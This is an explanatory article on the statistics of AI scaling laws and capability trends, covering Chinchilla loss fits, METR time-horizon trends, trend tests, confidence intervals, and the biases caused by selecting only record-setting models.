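# Goodness-of-fit tests and confidence intervals for AI scaling laws and capability trends

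## What is fitted, and what do a test and an interval claim about it?

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether data could plausibly have come from an assumed curve. A confidence interval gives a range for one of the curve's numbers, such as its slope. Researchers apply these standard tools to data about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to two kinds of curve. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss (its error at prediction) falls as the model, its training data or its training compute grows. The advice to train on about 20 tokens of text per model parameter comes from a scaling law. A trend relates the release dates of AI systems to some growing quantity, such as the compute used to train them. One such trend led to the claim that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months.

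An experimenter fitting a scaling law decides which models to train and can train one more where the curve looks doubtful, while an analyst fitting a capability trend has to use the models that companies chose to build and the dates they released them. Statisticians call the set of sizes or dates at which observations exist the design.

### Loss against size and data

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and described the final loss with this formula:

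$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This equation is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team went on to train. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is never fully predictable. The *N* term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the *D* term is the extra loss from training for finitely many steps on a finite sample of text. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. For example, a tenfold increase in *N* divides the *N* term by 10^α.

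Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to 240 runs that they reconstructed from a figure in the original paper. Their estimates, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, differ from the original paper's. They predict a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's own scale, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they predict 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974, most of which is E.

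The exponents matter in practice because they determine how to spend a compute budget. Training takes roughly C = 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), so at a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves a function of *N* alone:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As *N* grows, the middle term falls and the last one rises. The plot is a valley, known as an IsoFLOP curve, and its lowest point is the best model size for that budget. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by *N* gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and solving for *N* gives

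$$N_{opt} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The best model size therefore grows as C^a and the best amount of data as C^(1−a). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out, the fitted values of α and β are nearly equal, so *a* is close to one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with compute. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, *a* is 0.5126, so a model with ten times the compute should have about 3.3 times the parameters and train on 3.1 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues set out to correct earlier advice to use 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for the same increase.

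Researchers still fit the same five parameters. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), for example, fits them to grids of runs that also vary the training settings.

### Growth against release date

Anything that grows by a constant percentage makes a straight line once its logarithm goes on the vertical axis. With base-2 logarithms the line is

$$\log_2 y = c + s\,t$$

where *t* is the release date in years and the slope *s* is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time is 1/s. For base-10 logarithms, where the slope is in orders of magnitude per year, the doubling time is 0.301 divided by the slope, because log₁₀ 2 = 0.301.

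A symmetric interval for the slope always becomes lopsided when converted to a doubling time, which is one over the slope. If the slope is 2 doublings a year, give or take 1, the doubling time is 6 months, with an interval from 4 to 12 months. The distortion gets worse as the lower end of the slope's interval nears zero. If the interval includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit, and any slopes below zero correspond to halving times.

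Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, offer a real case. For 19 unusually large models from 2016 to 2022 they estimated that training compute grew by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Their doubling time for the same models is 10.7 months, with a range of 7.9 to 25.6. (They rounded the slopes for print, so dividing 0.301 by them does not give back exactly these months.)

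### From task results to a time horizon

An analyst can look up or estimate each model's training compute, but has to fit a curve to get each model's time horizon before fitting a trend across models. The time horizon measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

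Skilled professionals attempt a set of mostly software tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, and METR's staff estimate the length where no usable human time exists. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each AI separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, for the chance of success on a task of human length *t*:

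$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The fit has two unknowns per AI, the steepness *k* and the time horizon *h*. At t = h the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For an AI with a horizon of 60 minutes and k = 1 in natural logarithms, the curve gives an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks, a two-thirds chance on 30-minute tasks and a one-third chance on two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is four times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is close to the four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

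The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of *h* against release date. For 12 frontier models released from 2019 to 2025, the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval extends further below the estimate than above it because the slope's interval was itself asymmetric.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. It also says that METR does not measure every notable model, so the points on the chart reflect a choice of which models to measure.

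METR's estimates have also changed. METR (2026) used 228 tasks instead of 170 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a further update in November. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) disputes the method's assumed link between human time and difficulty, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) disputes its treatment of human times as exact.

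### The basic terms, on five invented points

Suppose that five AI systems came out a year apart, with the horizons below.

| Release year | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon | Value on the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 10 | 9 | +1 |

A **residual** is the observed value minus the value on the fitted curve. The system from year 1 is one doubling above the line, so its residual is +1. **Least squares** picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Here that line is 1 + 2t, and the sum is 4. Hoffmann and colleagues used a variant, the Huber loss, which gives outliers less influence.

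The **standard error** estimates how much the fitted slope would vary from sample to sample. The typical scatter, estimated from the residuals, is √(4/3) = 1.15 doublings, where the 3 is five points minus two fitted numbers. Dividing this by the spread of the dates, √10, gives a standard error of 0.37 for the slope. The same scatter over a longer span of years would give a smaller standard error.

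A **null hypothesis** is a definite claim that a test can reject. For a trend, it is usually the no-trend null, under which the expected value does not change with time and the true slope is zero. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as far from the null value as the one observed. In the example, the slope of 2 is about 5.5 standard errors from zero, and p = 0.012. If there were no trend and the scatter were independent and normally distributed, about 1.2% of samples would have a slope at least this steep, up or down. This does not mean there is a 1.2% chance that there is no trend. The null can also be a claim other than "no trend". Besiroglu and colleagues tested the null that the original Chinchilla parameters were correct, and rejected it.

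A **confidence interval** comes from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. With five points and two fitted numbers, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimated slope, from 0.84 to 3.16 doublings a year. The estimated doubling time is therefore 6 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 14.3 months. The 95% describes the procedure, since any one interval either contains the true value or misses it. The share of intervals that actually contain the true value, called coverage, can fall well below 95% when the procedure's assumptions fail.

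The **bootstrap** estimates the standard error by repeated refitting instead of a formula. It draws a new data set of the same size from the observed one, with replacement, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. One redraw of the five points might include year 1 twice and omit year 4, which lowers the slope from 2 to 1.42. Five points are too few for the bootstrap to work well. Besiroglu and colleagues redrew their 240 runs 4,000 times and took the standard error of α, 0.02, from the spread of the refitted values.

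**R-squared** is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for. The squared deviations of the five logarithms from their mean add up to 44, and their squared deviations from the line add up to 4, so R-squared is 1 − 4/44, or about 0.91.

**Misspecification** means that the assumed curve or the assumed pattern of errors doesn't match the process that generated the data. Suppose the refitted Chinchilla law is exactly true, data are unlimited, and an analyst leaves out *E* and fits a plain power law, with loss proportional to a power of *N*. The analyst would find an exponent of 0.08 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, 0.04 from 1 to 10 billion, and 0.02 from 10 to 100 billion, although the true exponent α is 0.35 throughout. More runs at the same sizes would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

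### Any trend, the right curve, and a well-known parameter

A small p-value bears on whether there is any trend, a high R-squared on whether the curve has the right shape, and a narrow interval on how precisely the data determine the curve's parameters. People often treat all three as evidence of the same thing.

A test can correctly detect a trend even when the fitted curve is wrong. Suppose a quantity with no noise takes the values 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 in five successive years. These are exact squares, so a straight line is the wrong curve. Least squares still gives a slope of 4, with p = 0.01 and an R-squared of 0.92, both slightly better than for the five invented systems. The 95% interval for the slope, 1.8 to 6.2, does not describe a fixed feature of the process, because the true slope rises from 0 to 8 over the period. The residuals, in order, are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, and this U-shape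 shows that the line is wrong, since the residuals from a correct curve would have no pattern.

R-squared doesn't show how precisely a parameter is estimated either. For the 19 large models, Sevilla and colleagues report an R-squared of 0.66 and the doubling time of 7.9 to 25.6 months. For 60 ordinary-sized models from the same years, R-squared is lower, at 0.48, but the range for the doubling time is much narrower, at 4.4 to 7.9 months. Individual models scatter more widely around the second line, but its doubling time is estimated more precisely because the line is steeper and is fitted to three times as many points.

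The formula itself is often the weak part of a scaling law. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula, which it calls the "quintessential" loss model, predicts poorly for runs with more compute than those in the fit, and that the errors grow as the gap in compute widens. A narrow interval on α does not reflect this problem, because the interval is calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct.

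An interval also depends on what we imagine varying when the study is repeated. For a scaling law, a laboratory could train the same model sizes again from different random starting points and see how far the exponents move. A capability trend can't be repeated this way, because nobody can rerun the years since 2019 with other companies making other models. METR's bootstrap keeps the list of AI systems fixed and resamples groups of related tasks, then tasks, then individual attempts. METR reads the interval around its 131-day estimate, 107 to 161 days, as showing how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. The interval leaves out chance in which models companies released. Even for a single system, the choice of tasks creates a lot of uncertainty. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes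 to 20 hours 25 minutes.

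## When is a test against "no trend" valid, and what does rejecting it show?

For the five invented systems, the fitted slope lay about 5.5 standard errors from zero. That ratio is the statistic of the usual test against the no-trend null, the slope t-test:

$$T = \frac{\hat{s}}{\mathrm{SE}(\hat{s})}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{s}) = \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

Here σ̂ is the typical scatter around the line, and the square root measures the spread of the dates. If the true slope is zero, *T* follows Student's t distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of points. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects "no trend" when |*T*| exceeds 4.30 for four points, 3.18 for five, 2.78 for six, and about 1.96 for hundreds.

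Those thresholds assume that the expected values lie on a straight line and that the errors around it are independent, equally spread at every date, and normally distributed. The straight-line assumption matters least for this test, although it is the one that people who distrust capability trends mostly doubt.

### A doubtful curve cannot create false alarms

If there is no trend, the expected value is the same at every date. A constant is a straight line with a slope of zero, so the linear model is exactly right and the residuals contain only noise, as the standard error formula assumes. If the noise also meets the test's other assumptions, the test rejects the true null 5% of the time. This rate is the test's size, and it does not depend on assuming exponential growth or any other curve.

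The same reasoning appears in medical statistics. *A comparison of methods to adjust for continuous covariates*, a paper on randomised trials, notes that assuming the wrong shape for a relationship generally affects results only when a relationship exists.

So if a test against "no trend" rejects too often, the cause is the errors or how the points got into the data set. *The robusTest package* (2022) reports simulations of two variables that were uncorrelated but still dependent, as happens when the spread of one changes with the other. The ordinary Pearson correlation test, which is algebraically the same as the slope t-test, rejected about 37% of the time instead of 5%. For regression slopes, *Models as Approximations I* (2014) notes that large noise at the extremes of the range makes the usual standard error too small. METR's horizons show this pattern slightly. Its 95% intervals for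 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the earliest and latest models in the example below, are each about 2.1 doublings wide, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 for the four models between them.

Selecting which models to include can cause a worse problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* says that earlier analyses by METR and by Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, kept only the models that beat every previous release by default. Each model in such a series scores higher than the one before it, so the series has to rise.

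The result of a test also depends on what "no trend" holds constant. If horizons became more spread out over the years while their average in minutes stayed the same, the average of their logarithms would fall, and a test on the log scale could correctly reject "no trend". Only the stronger null hypothesis that the whole distribution is the same at every date has the same meaning on every scale.

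### A wrong curve costs power

Power is how often a test rejects a false null, and here the assumed curve does matter. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, define the target of a fitted line without assuming that the truth is linear: it is the line that comes closest, in squared error, to the true curve over the places where the data fall. The slope of a least-squares line is also a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of points:

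$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(t_j-t_i)^2\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}(t_j-t_i)^2}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{y_j-y_i}{t_j-t_i}$$

If the expected values always increase over time, the slope between every pair of them is positive, whatever the shape of the curve. The average slope is then positive too, so with enough data the test will reject "no trend" for exponential, sigmoid and square-root growth alike.

A trend that rises and then falls can have an average slope of zero. For example, expected values of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 in five successive years give pairwise slopes that cancel exactly, so the fitted slope is zero. The slope test will almost never detect this change, however large it is relative to the noise. A rejection therefore supports only the claim that the weighted average slope differs from zero. *Models as Approximations I* favours interpreting slopes as such averages, but concedes that this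 interpretation may remain controversial.

Fitting a curve of the wrong shape makes a trend harder to detect, even when the trend rises throughout. Berk and colleagues split each departure from the best line into noise and nonlinearity, the gap between the line and the true curve. The slope test treats both as scatter, so the bend in the curve inflates the standard error and pulls *T* towards zero.

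### Tests that need no curve

A permutation test computes the p-value from reorderings of the data instead of from the t distribution. The analyst keeps the dates fixed, assigns the scores to them in every possible order, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of orders that give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. Six points have 720 orders, which a computer can list in full. For longer series, analysts draw a few thousand orders at random.

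A test against "no trend" can use any statistic. The Mann-Kendall test, the standard rank test for trend, counts the pairs of observations in which the later value is higher and subtracts the number in which it is lower. It uses only the order of the values, so the result is the same whether they are in minutes, logarithms of minutes or any other increasing scale.

Ciszewski, Söhl and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for no effect in regression problems*, fit any chosen family of curves to the data, record the R-squared, then refit the same family to each shuffled data set and compare. The test keeps its stated false-positive rate even if the family is wrong. In one example, they fitted a neural network to each of ten samples, each containing ten points with a strong but curved relation. In five of the samples, at least one of 200 shuffles gave a higher R-squared than the real data. A very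 flexible model fits noise so well that its R-squared is barely higher when there is a real relation. They also say that rejecting the null does not guarantee that the model is suitable.

The permutation test requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the values is equally likely under the null. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but values can have no trend without being exchangeable. *Randomization Inference* (2024) shows that permuting the data gives an exact test of a zero slope when the predictor is independent of the errors, but that the test can fail if the two are merely uncorrelated. Dividing the statistic by a standard error that allows for the dependence makes the test valid in large samples, but this gives little assurance when there are only six models.

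*Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* (Romano and Tirlea, 2024) raises the same objection to the Mann-Kendall test, whose null hypothesis is that the observations are independent and identically distributed. A series with no trend can violate this assumption, for instance when neighbouring values tend to be similar, and the test may then reject too often however long the series is. The paper also shows that "trend" needs a definition, because a series that usually climbs but has rare, huge drops can rise in nearly every short window and still fall in the long run.

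### Six models from METR's table

The model horizons below come from METR's January 2026 table. They are based on the enlarged set of tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon than on the older set. The release dates come from Epoch AI. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so these values are an example, not current estimates.

| Model | Released | Days after GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
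|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 6.66 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

Least squares on the last column gives a slope of 0.00656 doublings a day, or one doubling every 153 days. The scatter around the line is 0.34 doublings, the standard error of the slope is 0.00043, and *T* is 15.1. The two-sided p-value is about 0.0001 and R-squared is 0.98.

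In the rank test, only one of the 15 pairs of models is out of order, because o3 came before Claude Opus 4 but has the longer horizon. Of the 720 possible orders, one has no pair out of order and five have exactly one. The one-sided test treats only rising orders as evidence of a trend, so its p-value is 6/720, or 0.008.

Fitting the line to the minutes instead of their logarithms lowers *T* to 2.4 and raises the p-value to 0.07, so the slope test no longer rejects at the 5% level. A straight line in minutes misses the bend in the data so badly that the growth looks like scatter. The rank test still gives a p-value of 6/720, because the order of the models hasn't changed.

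The choice of models matters as much as the scale. GPT-4 came out almost two years before the next model in the table, and it alone accounts for 77% of the squared spread of release dates, which the standard error depends on. Here are the same calculations on the log scale for progressively shorter windows.

| Models | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | Slope test, two-sided p | Rank test, one-sided p |
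|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 153 | 129 to 187 | 0.0001 | 6/720 = 0.008 |
| Without GPT-4 | 118 | 76 to 257 | 0.01 | 5/120 = 0.042 |
| From o3 onwards | 136 | 67 to no upper limit | 0.054 | 4/24 = 0.17 |

With or without GPT-4, the slope test and the one-sided rank test reject "no trend" at the 5% level. A two-sided rank test doubles the p-values in the last column, so without GPT-4 it does not reject at that level. The pace is also quite uncertain. Without GPT-4, the data are compatible with horizons doubling every 2.5 to 8.5 months. These intervals reflect the scatter of a handful of models around a line, whereas METR's own interval for the trend since 2023 reflects the choice of tasks.

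The p-values also depend on the points in this table being a random sample of the systems of their day. They probably aren't, because METR excluded from its re-estimates some models that were far from the frontier at release.

The tiny p-value for all six models does not support calling the trend exponential either. A bent line, with horizons constant at 3.5 minutes until early October 2023 and then doubling every 118 days, passes through GPT-4 exactly and leaves a sum of squared residuals of 0.28, compared with 0.47 for the straight line. The bent line has one more adjustable parameter, the date of the bend, so its closer fit does not prove it is right. But the data contain nothing between March 2023 and February 2025 to rule it out. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits METR's horizons with a sigmoid whose growth is fastest in June 2025, and that curve is as inconsistent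 with "no trend" as an exponential is.

### When the test does not reject

From o3 onwards, the estimated horizon rose from 121 minutes to 320 in about seven months, but neither test rejects "no trend" at the 5% level. Few people would conclude that progress had stopped, since there are only four models. Even if each model had a longer horizon than the last, a rank test would give a p-value of 1/24 one-sided and 1/12 two-sided, so a two-sided rank test on four models can never reject at the 5% level.

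An analyst can calculate the power of a slope test before seeing any results. With five models released at even intervals over six months, a true doubling time of seven months, and the scatter of 0.34 doublings from the six-model fit, the test detects the trend a little under 30% of the time. Spreading the same five releases over a year raises the power to about 75%. In the six-month case, an estimated slope of exactly zero would have a 95% interval of about −2.7 to +2.7 doublings a year, which includes horizons that double every four and a half months. Reporting "no significant trend" without that interval would badly mislead readers.

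*Randomization Inference* recounts a famous example of this mistake from psychology. In 1985 Gilovich and colleagues had Cornell basketball players take 100 shots each, to test whether a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. They could not reject the null that each player's shots were independent with a constant success rate, and many other researchers cited the result as proof that the "hot hand" is an illusion. Ritzwoller and Romano later calculated that the experiment had too few shots to detect realistic streaks.

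Improvement is also harder to detect near the top of a benchmark, because scores can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering a question correctly grow by 1 with each generation. One generation raises the score from 50% to 73%, but later ones raise it from 95.3% to 98.2%, 99.3% and 99.8%. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 98% varies by about 1.4 points by chance, so the last two gains are too small to distinguish from noise even though ability grew as fast as before. The time horizon has no formal maximum, but it becomes similarly hard to measure when a model can do nearly all the tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

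### Is "no trend" a null that anybody believes?

Nobody in the debate disputes that AI systems improved between 2019 and 2025, so rejecting "no trend" for the long trend in horizons adds little, even with a p-value of 0.0001. The confidence interval for the slope is more informative.

It can be unclear whether there is any trend when the time window is short or the measure is narrow, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) set off a dispute about such a case. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses automated tests to grade solutions to 500 real problems from open-source software projects. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written code as they would any proposed change. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's, with a standard error of 2.7, after METR adjusted for maintainers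 accepting only 68% of the original human-written solutions.

If the gap between automated benchmark scores and maintainers' acceptance rates grows over time, the scores increasingly overstate useful progress. Across five models, METR found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. This rejects "no trend" in the gap at the 10% level but not at 5%. When METR kept only models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the difference changed sign. METR calls this weak evidence, and even that may overstate it, because the standard errors don't account for chance in which models were sampled.

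The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, from Entropic Thoughts, drew a bolder conclusion from the same five acceptance rates: that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It predicted each model's rate from the other four. The mean squared error was 0.0129 for a sloping line, 0.0117 for a single step up, and 0.0100 for a constant.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Leaving out a real slope makes predictions worse, but so does estimating one from noisy data. On average, the line predicts better at the observed dates only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate. With five noisy points, a constant can easily predict better than a line even when the true trend is rising. The typical errors here are 10 percentage points for the constant and 11.4 for the line, which is not a decisive difference. The constant also predicts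 better than the step, so the same criterion would reject the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR describes as a large increase.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the sample in *Are LLMs not getting better?* mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops before Claude Opus 4.5. METR's breakdown of the rejections suggests another problem, which is that a yes-or-no measure misses some kinds of progress. The acceptance rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many solutions that would have failed the automated tests now failed only on code quality. Supporting the claim of a plateau would require enough models, reviewed in the same way, to produce a confidence interval for the slope that excludes any rate of improvement worth caring about.

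## How do record-only data and dependence between models distort the test?

Critics of *Are LLMs not getting better?* pointed out that mixing flagship models with cheaper ones can hide a trend. The usual fix is to keep only models that set a record or ranked near the top at release, but this can make a trend appear where there is none.

### Records rise even when nothing improves

Suppose every new model's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. The best of 10 draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. The best score so far therefore keeps rising, even though the hundredth model is on average no better than the first.

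Suppose eight models, released in turn, score 4, 1, 5, 3, 7, 2, 8 and 0. The later model scores higher in 14 of the 28 pairs and lower in the other 14, so the rank test shows no sign of a trend. If an analyst keeps only the record scores, the data are 4, 5, 7 and 8, which are strictly increasing and give a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or 0.042.

A one-sided rank test at the 5% level therefore rejects "no trend" if and only if there are at least four records. When the records come from 100 independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the test rejects "no trend" 81% of the time.

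A chart of the running maximum has the same problem. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, plots the largest training compute so far among the models in Epoch AI's database. That line can flatten but never fall, regardless of how much compute the models below it use.

### The selection rules in use

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* uses a softer rule, which counts a model as frontier if it was in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. A new model only has to beat the tenth-largest so far, but that threshold, like a record, never falls. If 100 models were independent draws from one normal distribution, the first ten would all qualify, and their expected value would be the distribution's mean. The hundredth would have a one in ten chance of qualifying, and if it did, its expected value would be about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean.

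The rule for selecting models affects the estimate. From 2010 to May 2024, training compute grew 5.3-fold a year for frontier models (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7) and 4.1-fold a year for all notable models (3.7 to 4.6). The intervals don't overlap, and the frontier interval is slightly narrower even though it rests on fewer models. One reason is that a top-10 rule excludes models that fall far below the trend line, so the remaining points have less scatter. In Epoch's cross-validation, the mean squared error was 0.74 for frontier models and 3.27 for notable ones.

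Epoch AI defined the frontier as the top 10 in one version of its database page and as the top 5 in another. In a separate analysis of what drives compute growth, it found similar slopes with the top 5, 10 or 15, which suggests that the exact cut-off matters little. The comparison can't show that selecting from the top is harmless, because all three versions do so.

METR selects the models in its trend line in two steps. It first chooses which models to measure, giving priority to evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI, but also evaluating some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. Its log of updates includes gpt-oss-120b, an open model added on the same day as OpenAI's flagship GPT-5, so the claim in the forum post *How to game the METR plot* that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier looks too strong. METR then chooses which of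 the measured models to use for the trend line. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) counts 28 measured models, 15 of which METR labelled state of the art.

Selection from an unchanging distribution can't plausibly explain METR's trend. The *n*th of a series of independent draws has a 1/*n* chance of being a record, so 28 draws give 3.9 records on average. If each of the 15 models set a record, it would take about 1.8 million releases to produce that many on average without progress. The number of records, rather than the p-value of a line fitted through them, therefore justifies rejecting the hypothesis of no progress.

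### Repairing the test

The simplest fix is to test all the releases, not only the records. Alternatively, the analyst can run a permutation test that shuffles all the scores and keeps only the records from each shuffle. For the eight invented scores, 9,080 of the 40,320 possible orders produce four or more records, so the corrected p-value is 0.23 instead of 0.042.

Both repairs need scores for the models that the selection left out, or at least an assumption about how many there were and how they varied. METR has no scores for the models it never measured.

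Selecting only record-setting models can also make a real trend look steeper if the number of competitors grows. The best of two models averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. Suppose the standard deviation among models from the same year is one doubling, and the field grows from two models to 20 over five years. The best model then gains 1.3 doublings more than the typical model, or about 0.26 a year. Three of METR's 15 models came out before 2023 and ten came out in 2024 and 2025, so an upward bias in its trend is plausible.

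Gains that come from having more entrants belong in an estimate of what the best available system can do, but they bias an estimate of how fast the underlying methods improve.

### Related models carry less information

Even if every release is tested, the models are not independent. Developers reuse data, code and staff from earlier models, and they copy each other's methods. Of the 15 models listed by Ge and colleagues, 11 come from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from xAI. Two are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months apart.

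Suppose that the deviations of neighbouring models from the trend have a correlation of ρ, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The series then carries about as much information as a smaller number of independent points, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With n = 15 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 15 × 0.5/1.5 = 5. The formula strictly applies to the mean of a long series, but it also works well for a slope through 15 evenly spaced points. With ρ = 0.5, the ordinary variance formula understates the slope's variance by a factor of about 2.9, close to the factor of 3 that the effective sample size implies. A slope that seems to be three standard errors from zero is then only about 1.7 away.

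### Spurious regression

The extreme case is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step. If the steps average zero, the expected value never changes and the no-trend null is true. But each step permanently shifts the series, so it wanders far from its starting point and can appear to have a trend.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one on the other. A test at the 5% level found a relationship in 76 of 100 simulations. In their first batch of simulations, the slope was on average 4.5 standard errors from zero, instead of the expected 0.8. They called for a threshold of 11.2 standard errors instead of the usual 2. In 1986 the econometrician Peter Phillips explained the result by showing that the test statistic has no stable distribution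 in this setting and grows with the square root of the length of the series.

The same thing happens when the second variable is time. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang) found that regressing a trendless random walk on time gives an R-squared of around 0.44, however long the series is. *Trend stationarity versus long-range dependence in time series analysis* (Marmol and Velasco, 2002) measured how often the slope test then rejects "no trend" at the 5% level.

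| Length of the random walk | False rejections |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87.6% |
| 250 | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.9% |

The test falsely rejects more often as data are added, because the ordinary standard error shrinks much faster than the slope's true sampling error. Even with 15 points, the false-rejection rate is about 60%.

Random walks also set more records than independent draws. A trendless walk of 28 values sets about six records on average, and 15 or more nearly 3% of the time. METR's record count is therefore much weaker evidence if all of one model's luck carries over to the next.

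### A line with noise, or a walk with drift

Two quite different processes can produce a steadily rising chart. In the first, observations scatter around a fixed line:

$$y_i = c + s\,t_i + e_i$$

In the second, called a random walk with drift, each observation starts from the last one:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + s + e_i$$

Both processes rise by *s* per period on average. In the first, an unusually good model has no effect on the next one, which falls near the line as usual. In the second, all later models start from the higher level.

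The width of the confidence interval depends heavily on which process generated the data. With evenly spaced observations, quadrupling the length of the series divides the slope's standard error by about eight for a linear trend with independent noise, but only by two for a random walk with drift. The natural estimate of the drift is the average step, which, as Nau points out in *Notes on the random walk model*, is the slope of the line from the first point to the last. The points in between affect only the estimate of how variable the steps are.

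The horizons of the five invented systems from the start of the report change by 3, 0, 2 and 4 doublings from one system to the next. The average is 2.25 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.85. The table compares the two assumptions for these systems and for the six METR models, with the variance of each METR step proportional to the time between releases.

| Data | Line with independent noise | Random walk with drift |
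|---|---|---|
| Five invented systems | 2.0 doublings a year (0.84 to 3.16), p = 0.012 | 2.25 doublings a year (−0.47 to 4.97), p = 0.08 |
| Six METR models | Doubling every 153 days (129 to 187), p = 0.0001 | Doubling every 151 days (77 days to 12 years), p = 0.045 |

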